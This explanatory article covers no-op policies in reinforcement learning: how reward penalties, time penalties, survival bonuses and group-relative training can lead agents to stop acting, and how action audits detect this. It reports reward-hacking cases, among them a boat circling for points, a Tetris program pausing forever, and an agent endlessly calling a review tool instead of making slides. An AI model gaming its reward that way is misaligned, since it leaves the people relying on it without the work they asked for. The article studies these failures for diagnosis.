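# No-op policies in reinforcement learning: why penalised agents stop acting, and how to find them by auditing their actions

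## What a no-op policy is

A no-op policy is a learned behaviour that does nothing, or nothing of consequence, when the task requires action. The term comes from computing, where a no-op ("no operation") is an instruction that changes nothing. No-op policies arise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. They are easy to miss because an inactive agent doesn't break anything and scores quite well on some tests.

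### The basic terms, in one example

A program that maintains a single pump is an example of an *agent*. The pump and everything around it are the *environment*. The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including, for example, whether a valve has jammed. The agent often receives only part of the state, called an *observation*, such as a pressure reading. At each step it chooses an *action*, which here is either to attempt a repair or to wait. The *reward* is 1 for a successful repair, -0.2 for a failed attempt and 0 for waiting. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. In this example, it ends when a repair succeeds or after five steps, whichever comes first.

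The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Two failed attempts followed by a success give −0.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.6. Many training methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the same episode has a return of −0.2 − 0.18 + 0.81 = 0.43. Without discounting, five failures in a row total −1, and five waits total 0.

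A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The designer's wish for a working pump affects the result only through the rewards.

The loss of 0.2 is an example of *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards or penalties to the task's own reward to guide learning. Real shaping schemes tend to have several such terms. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read patient records and place medical orders. Their reward gives 1.0 when the automatic grader passes the case and a partial credit of 0.10 or 0.25 for an order of the right type and structure. It subtracts 0.15 for an off-target order on a patient who needs none, and 0.20 for finishing without using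 any tool. They give partial credit because early exploration would otherwise earn nothing until the model happened on the exact correct order. They penalise needless orders because, with partial credit and no such penalty, the model learns to order every time. Shaping can therefore encourage or discourage action, and the pump's single penalty only discourages it. Waiting always earns more than a string of failures. Whether it also earns more than trying depends on how often attempts succeed, and a short break-even calculation can settle this before training begins.

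### Three forms of inaction

The simplest form is the explicit no-op, an action that the environment defines as doing nothing. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) describes Crafter, a small survival game for testing agents. The game has 17 actions, and number 0 is "Noop", which is always available. For the pump, the no-op is "wait". For a language-model agent, it is often the command that ends the task, issued before anything else.

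An effective no-op has the name of a real action but changes nothing and reveals nothing new, so a log of these actions makes the agent look busy. For example, the pump agent might tighten a bolt that is already tight, or reread a gauge it has just read.

An invalid action is one that the environment rejects or cannot execute in the current state. Validity usually depends on where the agent is and what it has. For example, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists rules for a corridor level of the game MiniHack, under which opening a door is valid only next to a closed door. Some environments return an error message for an invalid request, and others drop it silently. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited a benchmark in which a team of agents defends a simulated company network, and found that the simulator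 silently discards any action sent to an agent whose previous action is still running. The benchmark's documented observation does not include whether an agent is busy. The simulator also deducts a point for a "Restore" (resetting a machine from a clean image) whether it runs or is discarded. A defender could therefore request many actions and lose points for them while accomplishing little. This report therefore distinguishes the *requested action*, which the policy selected, from the *executed action*, which the environment carried out.

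The last two forms are harder to separate than their names suggest. Suppose a Crafter agent presses "do", the button for interacting with whatever is in front of it, while facing nothing it can interact with. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, describes the press as a no-operation. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression*, which uses a close reimplementation of Crafter, classes it as invalid. Both descriptions are right, since the press does nothing because it is invalid, but the cause is more useful for diagnosing an agent. Many invalid requests suggest that the policy has not learned the environment's rules or cannot see the facts they depend on, while many valid actions with no effect need some other explanation. If the environment gives no sign of a rejection, telling the two kinds of action apart requires a table of the rules or a reading of the simulator's code.

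### How to recognise an effective no-op

A workable definition of a no-op has to require that the action gives the agent no new information, as well as that it leaves the state unchanged. Reading a gauge for the first time doesn't change the pump, but it may be the agent's most useful action that day.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed such a test for *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, a study of decision models, which answer a question by choosing an option or giving a score instead of writing text. They worked with recorded runs of ALFWorld, a text-based household in which an agent types commands such as "go to", "take" and "clean". They label an action a no-op if it leaves the environment's state unchanged and either the same observation and action have already occurred or the environment's feedback indicates that the command was ineffective. A repeated observation shows that the agent learned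 nothing from the action.

In one run recorded by Liu and colleagues, an agent that must heat a mug and put it in a cabinet begins by typing "look" twice. Only the second "look" is a no-op. They used a decision model to score, from 0 to 1, whether each action had helped. The repeated "look" scored 0.25 when the model was given only the run up to that point and 0.23 when it was given the whole run. The score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76 with the whole run. It seems that no-ops can often be recognised as they happen, which makes them easier to count, even though the value of other actions may become clear only later.

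This test counts commands that the environment refuses as no-ops, so an auditor who applies it elsewhere and wants to count invalid actions separately must split them off. The test suits environments that change only when the agent acts, such as ALFWorld. A network under attack changes whatever the defender does, so the sensible comparison there is with the state that waiting would have produced. That requires a simulator that can run the same moment twice, once with the action and once with a wait.

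The remaining qualification is that an agent can move without getting anywhere. One that walks back and forth between two rooms changes the state at every step, so the test counts each step as a real action. A looser measure would catch this. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) ranks failed attempts by how many observations the agent met for the first time, which gives no credit for pacing. But novelty is a weak guide to usefulness. When the researchers resumed 246 pairs of failed attempts partway through, those with more new observations succeeded 4.47% of the time and those with fewer succeeded 3.25% of the time. The strict definition is better for counting inaction, but an action that isn't a no-op may still not be useful.

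### When doing nothing is right

In many jobs, an agent should do nothing most of the time. A monitoring agent that intervened at every reading, for example, would be worse than no agent. A no-op policy is therefore defined by what the agent does in cases that require action, and a high count of waits is not enough to identify one.

MedAgentBench illustrates the distinction with medical orders. It is a benchmark of 300 tasks in ten families in which a language-model agent queries a patient-record server and places orders. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that in some families the order depends on the patient's record, and ordering nothing is sometimes correct. One of the rules Mantravadi and colleagues used calls for potassium when the blood level is below 3.5 mEq/L. A patient at 2.8 is an *action-required case*, and a patient at 4.2 is a *no-action case*. In four task types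 of the benchmark's second version, between 70% and 97% of the instances were no-action cases. In the task type with the highest share, a perfect agent would place an order in about 3% of instances, so an agent that never ordered anything would match it in the other 97%.

The two agents may also differ in their lookups. A rightly passive agent reads the potassium level before stopping, while a no-op policy may stop without reading it. Neither places an order for the patient whose level is 4.2, so a grader that checks only the orders passes both. The difference in lookups is presumably why Mantravadi and colleagues penalised finishing with no tool use. However, lookups are only evidence of attention, since an agent can look everything up and still never place an order.

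### Reward hacking, and the paused Tetris game

Many no-op policies belong to a wider class of failures called *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the objective its designers wrote but not the one they had in mind. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual example, a highly active agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The points were a proxy for racing well, but the agent found a lagoon where it could keep scoring by circling and knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never needed to finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

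When waiting earns the most reward, an agent that waits has optimised exactly what its designers gave it. Mantravadi and colleagues put their own case in this category. Training on the uncorrected benchmark produced a model that passed none of the cases requiring an order, and they blamed the design of the evaluation rather than the model. Sometimes, however, acting would earn more and training settles on inaction anyway. Such an agent fails the written objective as well as the intended one, and rewriting the objective may not fix the problem.

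The best-known example of a machine that wins by not playing involves Tetris. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a pair of programs for playing old Nintendo games automatically. The paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer-science conference, but the programs were real. The first program takes a short recording of a person playing and looks for locations in the console's memory whose values tend to go up, on the assumption that winning makes some value rise. The second tries sequences of button presses in an emulator and keeps those that lead to increases in these values.

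The program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The software learned an objective from the recording, then searched for inputs by running the emulator forward and comparing the results. It did not train a policy, though later retellings often describe an AI that *learned* to pause. In the abstract for a talk on the work, Murphy makes the same distinction between a program that deduces what winning is and one that searches for it. The case is good evidence that a crude objective can favour inaction, but it is not evidence about how a policy drifts into inaction during training.

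The same software also paused Bubble Bobble, waiting about a thousand frames until it found a promising continuation. It then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters, so the wait was useful. Murphy suspected that paused states looked like modest progress because some bytes, such as the position in the music, kept advancing. A test for effective no-ops that compares raw memory would make the same mistake, so it should exclude clocks and counters.

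### Counting actions instead of trusting the score

An *action-distribution audit* counts an agent's actions, overall and by type of situation, and compares the counts with what the task requires. For the pump, it would set the number of repair attempts on a jammed valve beside the number on a healthy one. The basic quantity is the frequency of an action a. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), a study that tracked how often an agent moved forward or turned as its training went on, computes it over n episodes, the i-th of which has T_i steps, as

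$$f_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbb{I}(a = a_t^i)\right)$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the agent took action a at step t of episode i, and 0 otherwise. Averaging within each episode before averaging across them matters a good deal here. Suppose an agent finishes at once in nine episodes and takes 91 actions in a tenth, the last of them "finish". Pooling all 100 actions puts "finish" at 10%. The formula puts it at 90%, which is much closer to what the agent is like.

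An average score cannot replace these counts, because very different behaviour can produce similar scores. On a corrected version of MedAgentBench, Mantravadi and colleagues recorded overall pass rates of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 74.2% for GPT-4o. The two models were close on action-required cases, at 77.3% and 74.7%, but far apart on no-action cases, at 93.3% and 68.9%. The larger gap has little effect on the overall rates because only 45 of the 508 cases were no-action cases. Scores can also differ when behaviour is the same. Rice and colleagues switched off a check that normally keeps a published network defender from sending orders to busy agents. The defender's score fell by 145.98 points per episode, more than its entire usual loss of about 131, although the simulator executed the same actions at every step.

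## Working out before training whether inaction pays

To find the break-even point between trying and waiting, suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, earns G on success and costs c on failure, while waiting earns 0. One attempt then has an expected reward of pG − (1 − p)c, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{G + c}$$

For the pump, G = 1 and c = 0.2, so the threshold success rate is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. If an agent has barely learned the repair and succeeds 5% of the time, the expected value of an attempt is 0.05 − 0.19 = −0.14, so waiting is better. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.08 = +0.52.

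The five-step episode increases the expected gain or loss but doesn't change the threshold, because a failed attempt leaves the agent with the same choice. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of steps makes 4.52 attempts on average at p = 0.05, with an expected return of −0.63, and 1.65 attempts at p = 0.6, with an expected return of +0.86.

The p in the formula must be the probability of success given what the agent can observe. Suppose some pumps have a jammed valve, which the agent repairs 60% of the time, and the rest have a fault that it repairs only 5% of the time. If the gauge reads the same for both, and a share x of the pumps have jammed valves, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 + 0.55x. That exceeds 1/6 only when x is above about 21%. Below this share, waiting is the best policy on every pump, including those with jammed valves. Trying once to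 find out doesn't help, since a failure makes the harder fault more likely. A sensor that distinguished the two faults would make jammed valves worth trying to repair, without any change to the reward.

The same rule applies to a language model deciding whether to answer a question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses instructions under which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 4 points, giving thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8 respectively. Another of its instructions has no penalty but offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which again gives a threshold of 0.75. If waiting earns w, acting is worthwhile only when p > (w + c)/(G + c), so rewarding inaction raises the threshold just as punishing failure does.

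The rule also helps find mistakes. One instruction, adapted from an earlier preprint, requires more than 75% confidence, but the preprint gave a penalty of 2 points, which implies a threshold of only two thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses the correct penalty of 3 points.

A designer can also start from the threshold and derive the rewards. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a mistake and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the chosen threshold. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering has an expected score of p − τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. At τ = 1/6, the rewards are 5/6 and −1/6, which are the pump's 1 and −0.2 scaled down. The paper cautions that this scheme provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of success. An agent that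 underestimates p will wait when it should act, even if the rewards are well chosen.

### Charges for acting, time penalties and survival bonuses

Many tasks need a long run of actions before any reward arrives, and small charges add up. A goal worth 1 that takes 100 actions at 0.01 each nets exactly 0. Discounting makes this worse because the charges come early and the goal comes late. For a goal that arrives with the n-th action, at a charge of k per action, the return is

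$$\gamma^{n-1}G - k\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, the goal reward discounted to the start of the episode is 0.37 and the discounted penalties total 0.63, so the net return is about −0.26. An agent that does nothing gets 0. At these settings, the return is slightly positive for a task of 69 actions but negative for one of 70, so a designer who tests the reward on short tasks may not notice the problem.

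The agent also incurs the penalties when it fails. If it reaches the goal with probability p and uses all n actions either way, then without discounting, acting is better than doing nothing only when p > nk/G. Even with the penalty halved to 0.005, the 100-action task is worth starting only if the agent succeeds more than half the time, or more than about 86% of the time with discounting.

A time penalty subtracts reward at every step. This removes the advantage of standing still, since an idle agent keeps losing reward until the time limit. But if the agent can end the episode itself, quitting may give the highest return. For example, a language-model agent might lose 0.01 per step, earn 1 for success and be free to finish at any time. Succeeding in 100 steps then gives a return of 0, while finishing at once gives -0.01. If the task takes more than 101 steps, finishing at once gives the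 higher return.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small environments for diagnosing learning algorithms, contains this problem in its simplest form. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The best policy is to leave at once if every step earns −1, and never to leave if every step earns +1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards short or long episodes does well on one version and badly on the other, so running both exposes the bias.

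Time penalties are much safer when completing the task is the only way to end the episode. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent earns reward for behaviour that a second network can't tell apart from an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that in the simpler environments, agents with a negative reward learned to complete the task even without expert demonstrations, only because completing it ended the episode. This result could easily be mistaken for successful imitation. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that where an episode can also end in other ways, such as the agent's death, a heavy penalty may instead favour the shortest path to any ending.

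A survival bonus rewards the agent for every step it remains in the episode. It suits a task such as balancing a pole, where the aim is to stay upright. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the bonus competes with the reward for reaching it. A bonus of b per step, collected indefinitely, is worth b/(1 − γ). With b = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 that is 5, so an agent that can stand still safely has no reason to end the episode by reaching a goal worth 1.

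A positive reward for standing still doesn't always make it the best policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) analysed a published driving reward that depends largely on how close the car is to a desired speed, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. If the desired speed is 30 km/h, a stationary car earns 0.25 per time step, but a car travelling at that speed earns 1.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

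Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of reward shaping that avoids these problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from state s to state s' is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen (2016), in seminar slides that share the paper's title, illustrates the idea with a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so a rider can go back and forth for ever, gaining 1 each time. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who saw this happen in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the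 starting point. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each place towards the goal, a move back takes away the 3 that the move forward added. The round trip then loses 2, as it did before shaping.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards for an episode that passes through states s₀ to s_N:

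$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel and the sum telescopes. The term Φ(s₀) can't affect the choice of policy because it is fixed before the agent acts. The remaining term, γ^N Φ(s_N), is zero if the final state has zero potential, and tends to zero if the episode never ends and γ is below 1. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

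Potential-based shaping therefore can't change whether inaction is optimal. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly argue that the incentive to end an episode at the goal has to come from the task's own reward, because potentials can't create it.

The guarantee doesn't cover a fixed penalty for acting. A failed repair and a wait both leave the pump broken, so they have the same s and s', and F must be the same too. But the pump's reward is −0.2 for a failed repair and 0 for a wait, and no choice of Φ can reproduce that difference. Ng and colleagues also showed that any added reward outside their form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For the pump, the designer would need to know p. Trying is best for any p above zero without the penalty, but waiting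 is best for p up to 1/6 with it, so the penalty changes the best policy for every p between 0 and 1/6.

This argument assumes that the penalty is there only to guide the agent. If each failed attempt used up a part worth 0.2, the penalty would be part of the task itself, and an agent with a 5% chance of success would be right to wait.

### Why the end of an episode needs a potential of zero

Suppose γ = 0.99 and every state has a potential of −100. An agent that stands still earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = +1 on every step. This looks like a survival bonus, and Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1).

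The best policy doesn't change, as long as the state that ends the episode has a potential of zero. The last step then earns 0 + 100 from the shaping instead of 1. An agent that finishes on its first step collects 100, and an agent that stands still forever collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is also 100. An agent that finishes on step 50 gets the same discounted total, so the policies differ only in how much of the task's own reward they earn.

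Now suppose that the final state has a potential of −100 like the others. The last step then earns only 1, and an agent that finishes after N steps collects 100(1 − 0.99^N). That is 9.6 for an episode of 10 steps, 63 for one of 100 steps and 100 for one that never ends. A goal worth 1 can't make up the difference, so standing still is now the best policy and the shaping is a true survival bonus. A potential of +100 would instead subtract 1 from the agent's reward for every step it stayed.

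Grześ gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with a potential of zero, the totals are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward has the higher total whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. An agent choosing between finishing a job and giving up could face the same distortion.

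He solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state can still keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. He had earlier proposed setting the last shaping *reward* to zero, but that doesn't work because the misleading difference in potential can occur one state before the end. In the example where the potential is −100 everywhere, the earlier method would give nothing to an agent that finished at once and 100 to one that never finished.

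The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training will find it. Müller and Kudenko tested an ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. When the agent's initial value estimates were −1 or 1, it failed to converge within 100,000 training steps, whereas a starting value of 0.01 worked well. The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the many methods that change their shaping during training, and lists the effects of reward normalisation and of reusing old experience as further things to check.

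### Checking the order of four trajectories

Most real rewards have several terms, so comparing whole episodes is easier than deriving a threshold for each term. The designer writes down an idle trajectory, a random one, a failing one and a competent one, then adds up the rewards for each, using the same time limit and ending rules as training. It helps to calculate these returns both with and without the discount factor. The designer then checks whether the returns rank the trajectories as a person would.

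The table does this for a jammed valve, without discounting. The random agent attempts a repair on half of its steps and succeeds in 5% of its attempts. The competent agent attempts one on every step and succeeds in 60%. The second and third rows add or subtract 0.3 on every step. The "quits" column is for an agent that can also end the episode after one step.

| Reward | Waits to the end | Quits at once | Random | Always fails | Competent |
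|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 0.86 |
| With a bonus of 0.3 per step | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| With a penalty of 0.3 per step | −1.50 | −0.30 | −1.76 | −2.50 | 0.36 |

Under the original reward, the competent agent has the highest return. But waiting has a higher return than acting at random, and an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so training may lead it to stop trying before it becomes competent. With the bonus, waiting has the highest return, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy more reliably. With the penalty, the competent agent has the highest return again, but only if the repair is easy enough. If the agent succeeded only 30% of the time, its return would fall to −0.39 and quitting at once would be the best option.

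The designer should repeat the exercise for a case that needs no action, such as a healthy pump, where the idle trajectory should rank first. A reward that ranks trajectories correctly in one kind of case can easily rank them wrongly in the other.

### The crash risk at which driving beats staying parked

Knox and colleagues used this kind of comparison as one of eight checks on rewards for autonomous driving. They studied ten papers in detail, and for the nine that gave enough information, they estimated the return of a car that stays parked, a car that drives well but crashes halfway, and a car that arrives safely. They presumed that stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision. In seven of the nine papers, the car that crashed had a higher return than the parked car.

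The reward in the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts almost nothing for damage, so a car that crashes after 500 metres earns 501 points and a parked car earns 0. This is the reverse of the pump's problem, since the penalty for failure is too small to favour inaction even when inaction is right.

The other two rewards put the three trajectories in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a safe arrival must be for driving to match staying parked:

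$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

If parking earns 0, a crash earns −c and arriving earns G, this becomes c/(G + c), the threshold for the pump.

One of the two rewards, for crossing road junctions, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Staying parked until the 20-second limit returns −1, a crossing that takes four seconds returns 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −10.1. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked if the probability of crossing safely is above 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. This allows a crash risk of up to about 16.5% per crossing, which corresponds to one collision every 0.11 km. Without the time penalty, the threshold would be 10/11 and the acceptable risk about 9%.

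All of these rewards are far too lenient for real roads. Knox and colleagues estimated that none of the nine requires an agent to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of them was for a racing game. But succeeding in 83.5% of crossings is hard for an agent that has just started to learn, and until it can, it earns more reward on average by staying parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy collision penalty can leave an agent stuck in this way. They would still keep the penalty appropriate to the task and help the agent past this stage by other means, such as a better starting policy or temporary shaping.

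The calculation needs details that papers often omit. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending rules and step length, and Knox and colleagues had to write to the other nine papers' authors. These details can matter as much as the penalties. The junction task has a 60-second limit when something blocks the car's view, which raises the penalty for staying parked from 1 to 3. If the other two returns stay the same, the threshold drops to 0.65, and the reward favours driving at a crash risk of up to 35% in the situations where the car can see least.

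## How training reaches inaction when acting would pay more

A pump agent that repairs jammed valves 60% of the time gains 0.52 on average from an attempt, while one that succeeds 5% of the time loses 0.14. Training starts with an agent like the second. Its early attempts mostly fail, so training makes attempts less likely, and the agent gets less of the practice it needs to become competent. It can get stuck always waiting, even though a competent agent would get more reward under the same reward function.

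### The gradient of a two-action policy

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in whatever direction increases the expected return. For a single decision between attempting a repair and waiting, one parameter θ is enough. The probability of an attempt is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

This is a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. With two actions, only the difference between the scores matters, and θ is that difference. If an attempt is worth v on average and waiting is worth 0, the expected reward is qv, and its gradient is

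$$\frac{d(qv)}{d\theta} = q(1-q)\,v$$

An untrained agent that attempts a repair half the time has q = 0.5 and v = −0.14, so the gradient is −0.035 and training lowers θ. Training keeps lowering θ until the success rate rises above the break-even point of 1/6.

The factor q(1 − q) makes the change hard to reverse. If the agent became fully competent after q had fallen to 0.01, the gradient would be +0.005, compared with +0.13 at q = 0.5. The same factor slows the decline, so q never reaches zero. If v stays the same, q eventually falls in inverse proportion to the length of training.

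Whether the agent escapes depends on how fast it improves. Give the success rate p a parameter φ of the same kind, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). The gradient for φ is

$$1.2\,q\,p(1-p)$$

where 1.2 is the difference in reward between success and failure. The factor q is there because the agent only improves by trying. Skill therefore rises while the probability of trying falls, and each affects the other.

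When the two equations are solved together from q = 0.5 and p = 0.05, how far q falls depends heavily on the relative learning rates. If both parameters have the same learning rate, q falls to 31% before p reaches 1/6, then recovers. If the learning rate for skill is a quarter of the rate for q, q falls to 1.3%, and if it is a tenth, q falls to about one attempt in 200,000. The agent recovers in all three cases under the exact equations, but actual training uses a limited number of sampled episodes, so the third agent might never try again.

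Language models that can decline to answer face the same choice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies training with a penalty for errors and a score of 0 for abstaining. The trained model drifts towards answering nothing, even when its confidence is above the break-even point. This drift slows over time, and the model can eventually escape, but exponentially late.

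Trainers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two policies. The paper argues that this penalty fails to prevent the drift. The pump example suggests that it fails because its gradient fades along with the gradient of the reward. With a penalty weight β and a starting value θ₀, the penalty's gradient is βq(1 − q)(θ − θ₀). With β = 0.01 and q starting at 0.5, the two gradients balance only when the agent's attempt rate has fallen to about one in 1.2 million.

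Many training methods also subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward, from the reward it receives. The difference is the *advantage*. For the untrained pump agent, the baseline is −0.07. Waiting has a reward of 0 but an advantage of +0.07, so training reinforces it.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a blog post, argues that this step drives policies towards a single action. In its example, a model chooses between the words "wedding" and "party", which earn rewards of 1 and 0.5. After "wedding" has raised the baseline to 1, "party" has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely, despite its positive reward. This makes it harder to find a still better sentence that begins with "party". Commenters replied that the baseline fluctuates only because of the learning rate, and that the real problem is too little exploration. Their explanation fits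 the pump better, since the derivation above leads to waiting even though it uses no baseline.

### Group-relative training and the idle run

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes GRPO as comparing a small set of runs from the same prompt. The method therefore needs no separate network to estimate the baseline. In the simplest form, a run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The table gives the advantages for four runs on a jammed valve, each with one decision.

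| Outcome of the four runs | Group mean | Failed run | Successful run | Idle run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fail, one waits | −0.15 | −0.05 | – | +0.15 |
| Two fail, one succeeds, one waits | +0.15 | −0.35 | +0.85 | −0.15 |
| All four fail | −0.20 | 0 | – | – |
| Three fail, one waits, no penalty | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the first row, training reinforces only the idle run. At a success rate of 5%, three attempts all fail 86% of the time, so this outcome is much more common than the one in the second row. Because of the penalty, the agent learns to wait from groups with no successes, which would otherwise teach it nothing.

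Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they don't remove the bias. If three quarters of the runs act, the idle runs have an average advantage of +0.105 at any group size, because attempts still lose reward on average.

Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes the advantages in the first row to −0.58 and +1.73. A penalty of 0.02 would give the same numbers, because the division removes the scale of the rewards. At that penalty, an attempt is worth +0.031 on average, so the agent should try. But in groups of three attempts and one idle run, the idle run's advantage still averages about +1.4, even counting the groups with successes. A reward that passes the break-even test can therefore still train the agent to wait.

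*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an agent trained with GRPO to make presentations. The model was usable at step 200, but by step 1,000 it called a tool for reviewing the presentation on all 35 turns and made no slides. The review tool always reported success, while the more productive tools could fail and bring negative rewards. The agent received a reward of 0.01 per turn, or 0.35 in total.

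Its average reward had meanwhile risen from about −1 towards 0 during training, which looks like steady progress. The case shows how easy it is to miss that an agent has stopped working when its reward curve is improving. It doesn't isolate the trap, though, because the reward for reviewing an empty presentation was itself a mistake.

### The attacker that never chose "connect"

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of rewarding invalid actions. The agent attacked a simulated network of ten machines. It could exploit a weakness on a machine, exploit one on another machine, or "connect", which uses stolen credentials to take over a machine. For each action, the agent also had to choose details such as the target and the credentials, and most combinations were invalid.

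The original simulator crashed on invalid actions, so Kunz and colleagues added a software layer that replaces each one with a random valid action, without signalling the change to the agent. They trained attackers with A2C, a standard policy gradient method, on a network with no defender.

| Reward after an invalid request | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
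| 0 | 359 |

The penalised attacker never chose "connect", so it never moved through the network. It took only actions that were always valid, even though they earned nothing. An attacker that knew which connections were valid could have made them without a penalty and earned more. But to learn which ones are valid, an attacker must first make many invalid requests, each with a penalty of 1.

The comparison between −1 and 0 is good evidence that the penalty stopped the attacker from exploring, but it doesn't show that the attacker scoring 359 would have beaten an idle one under the penalised reward. That attacker made as many as 2,000 requests per episode, and penalties for more than 359 invalid ones would have taken its total below zero.

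In the middle condition, the agent receives credit for an action it didn't request, so it has trouble learning which requests work. This differs from simply having no penalty, so the rise from 283 to 359 measures the removal of misleading credit. Some of the rise may also be noise, since Kunz and colleagues give no intervals for these scores. Another A2C attacker, trained with a reward of 0 for invalid requests, scored 320.6 ± 34.1 on the same undefended network.

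The random valid actions that replace invalid requests are a further complication, because they advance the attack surprisingly well. In a separate test against a random defender, with episodes of about 140 steps, a random attacker scored 61.2 and a trained one 72.6. An attacker that makes only valid requests gets no replacements, so the penalised agent lost this help as well. Separating the effects would require repeating the experiment with invalid requests executing nothing, and logging the requested and executed actions separately.

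A penalty for invalid actions is unlikely to discourage acting in general when it applies as rarely as it did in *PGPO* (2026). Invalid actions made up 0.33% of actions in its training data for ALFWorld and 1.69% for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and these rates fell to 0.04% and 0.13% in the last 30 training steps.

Kunz and colleagues also found that an attacker can fail to learn because its episodes end too early. They trained an attacker and a defender together, and ended the episode whenever the defender took too much of the network offline. The untrained defender did this often, so the attacker kept having to start again. After this training, the attacker scored 6 on an undefended network. When they let these episodes continue, it scored 309.7 on the undefended network, although another of their tables gives 117.9 for what seems to be the same attacker.

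### Repeating an action that costs more than waiting

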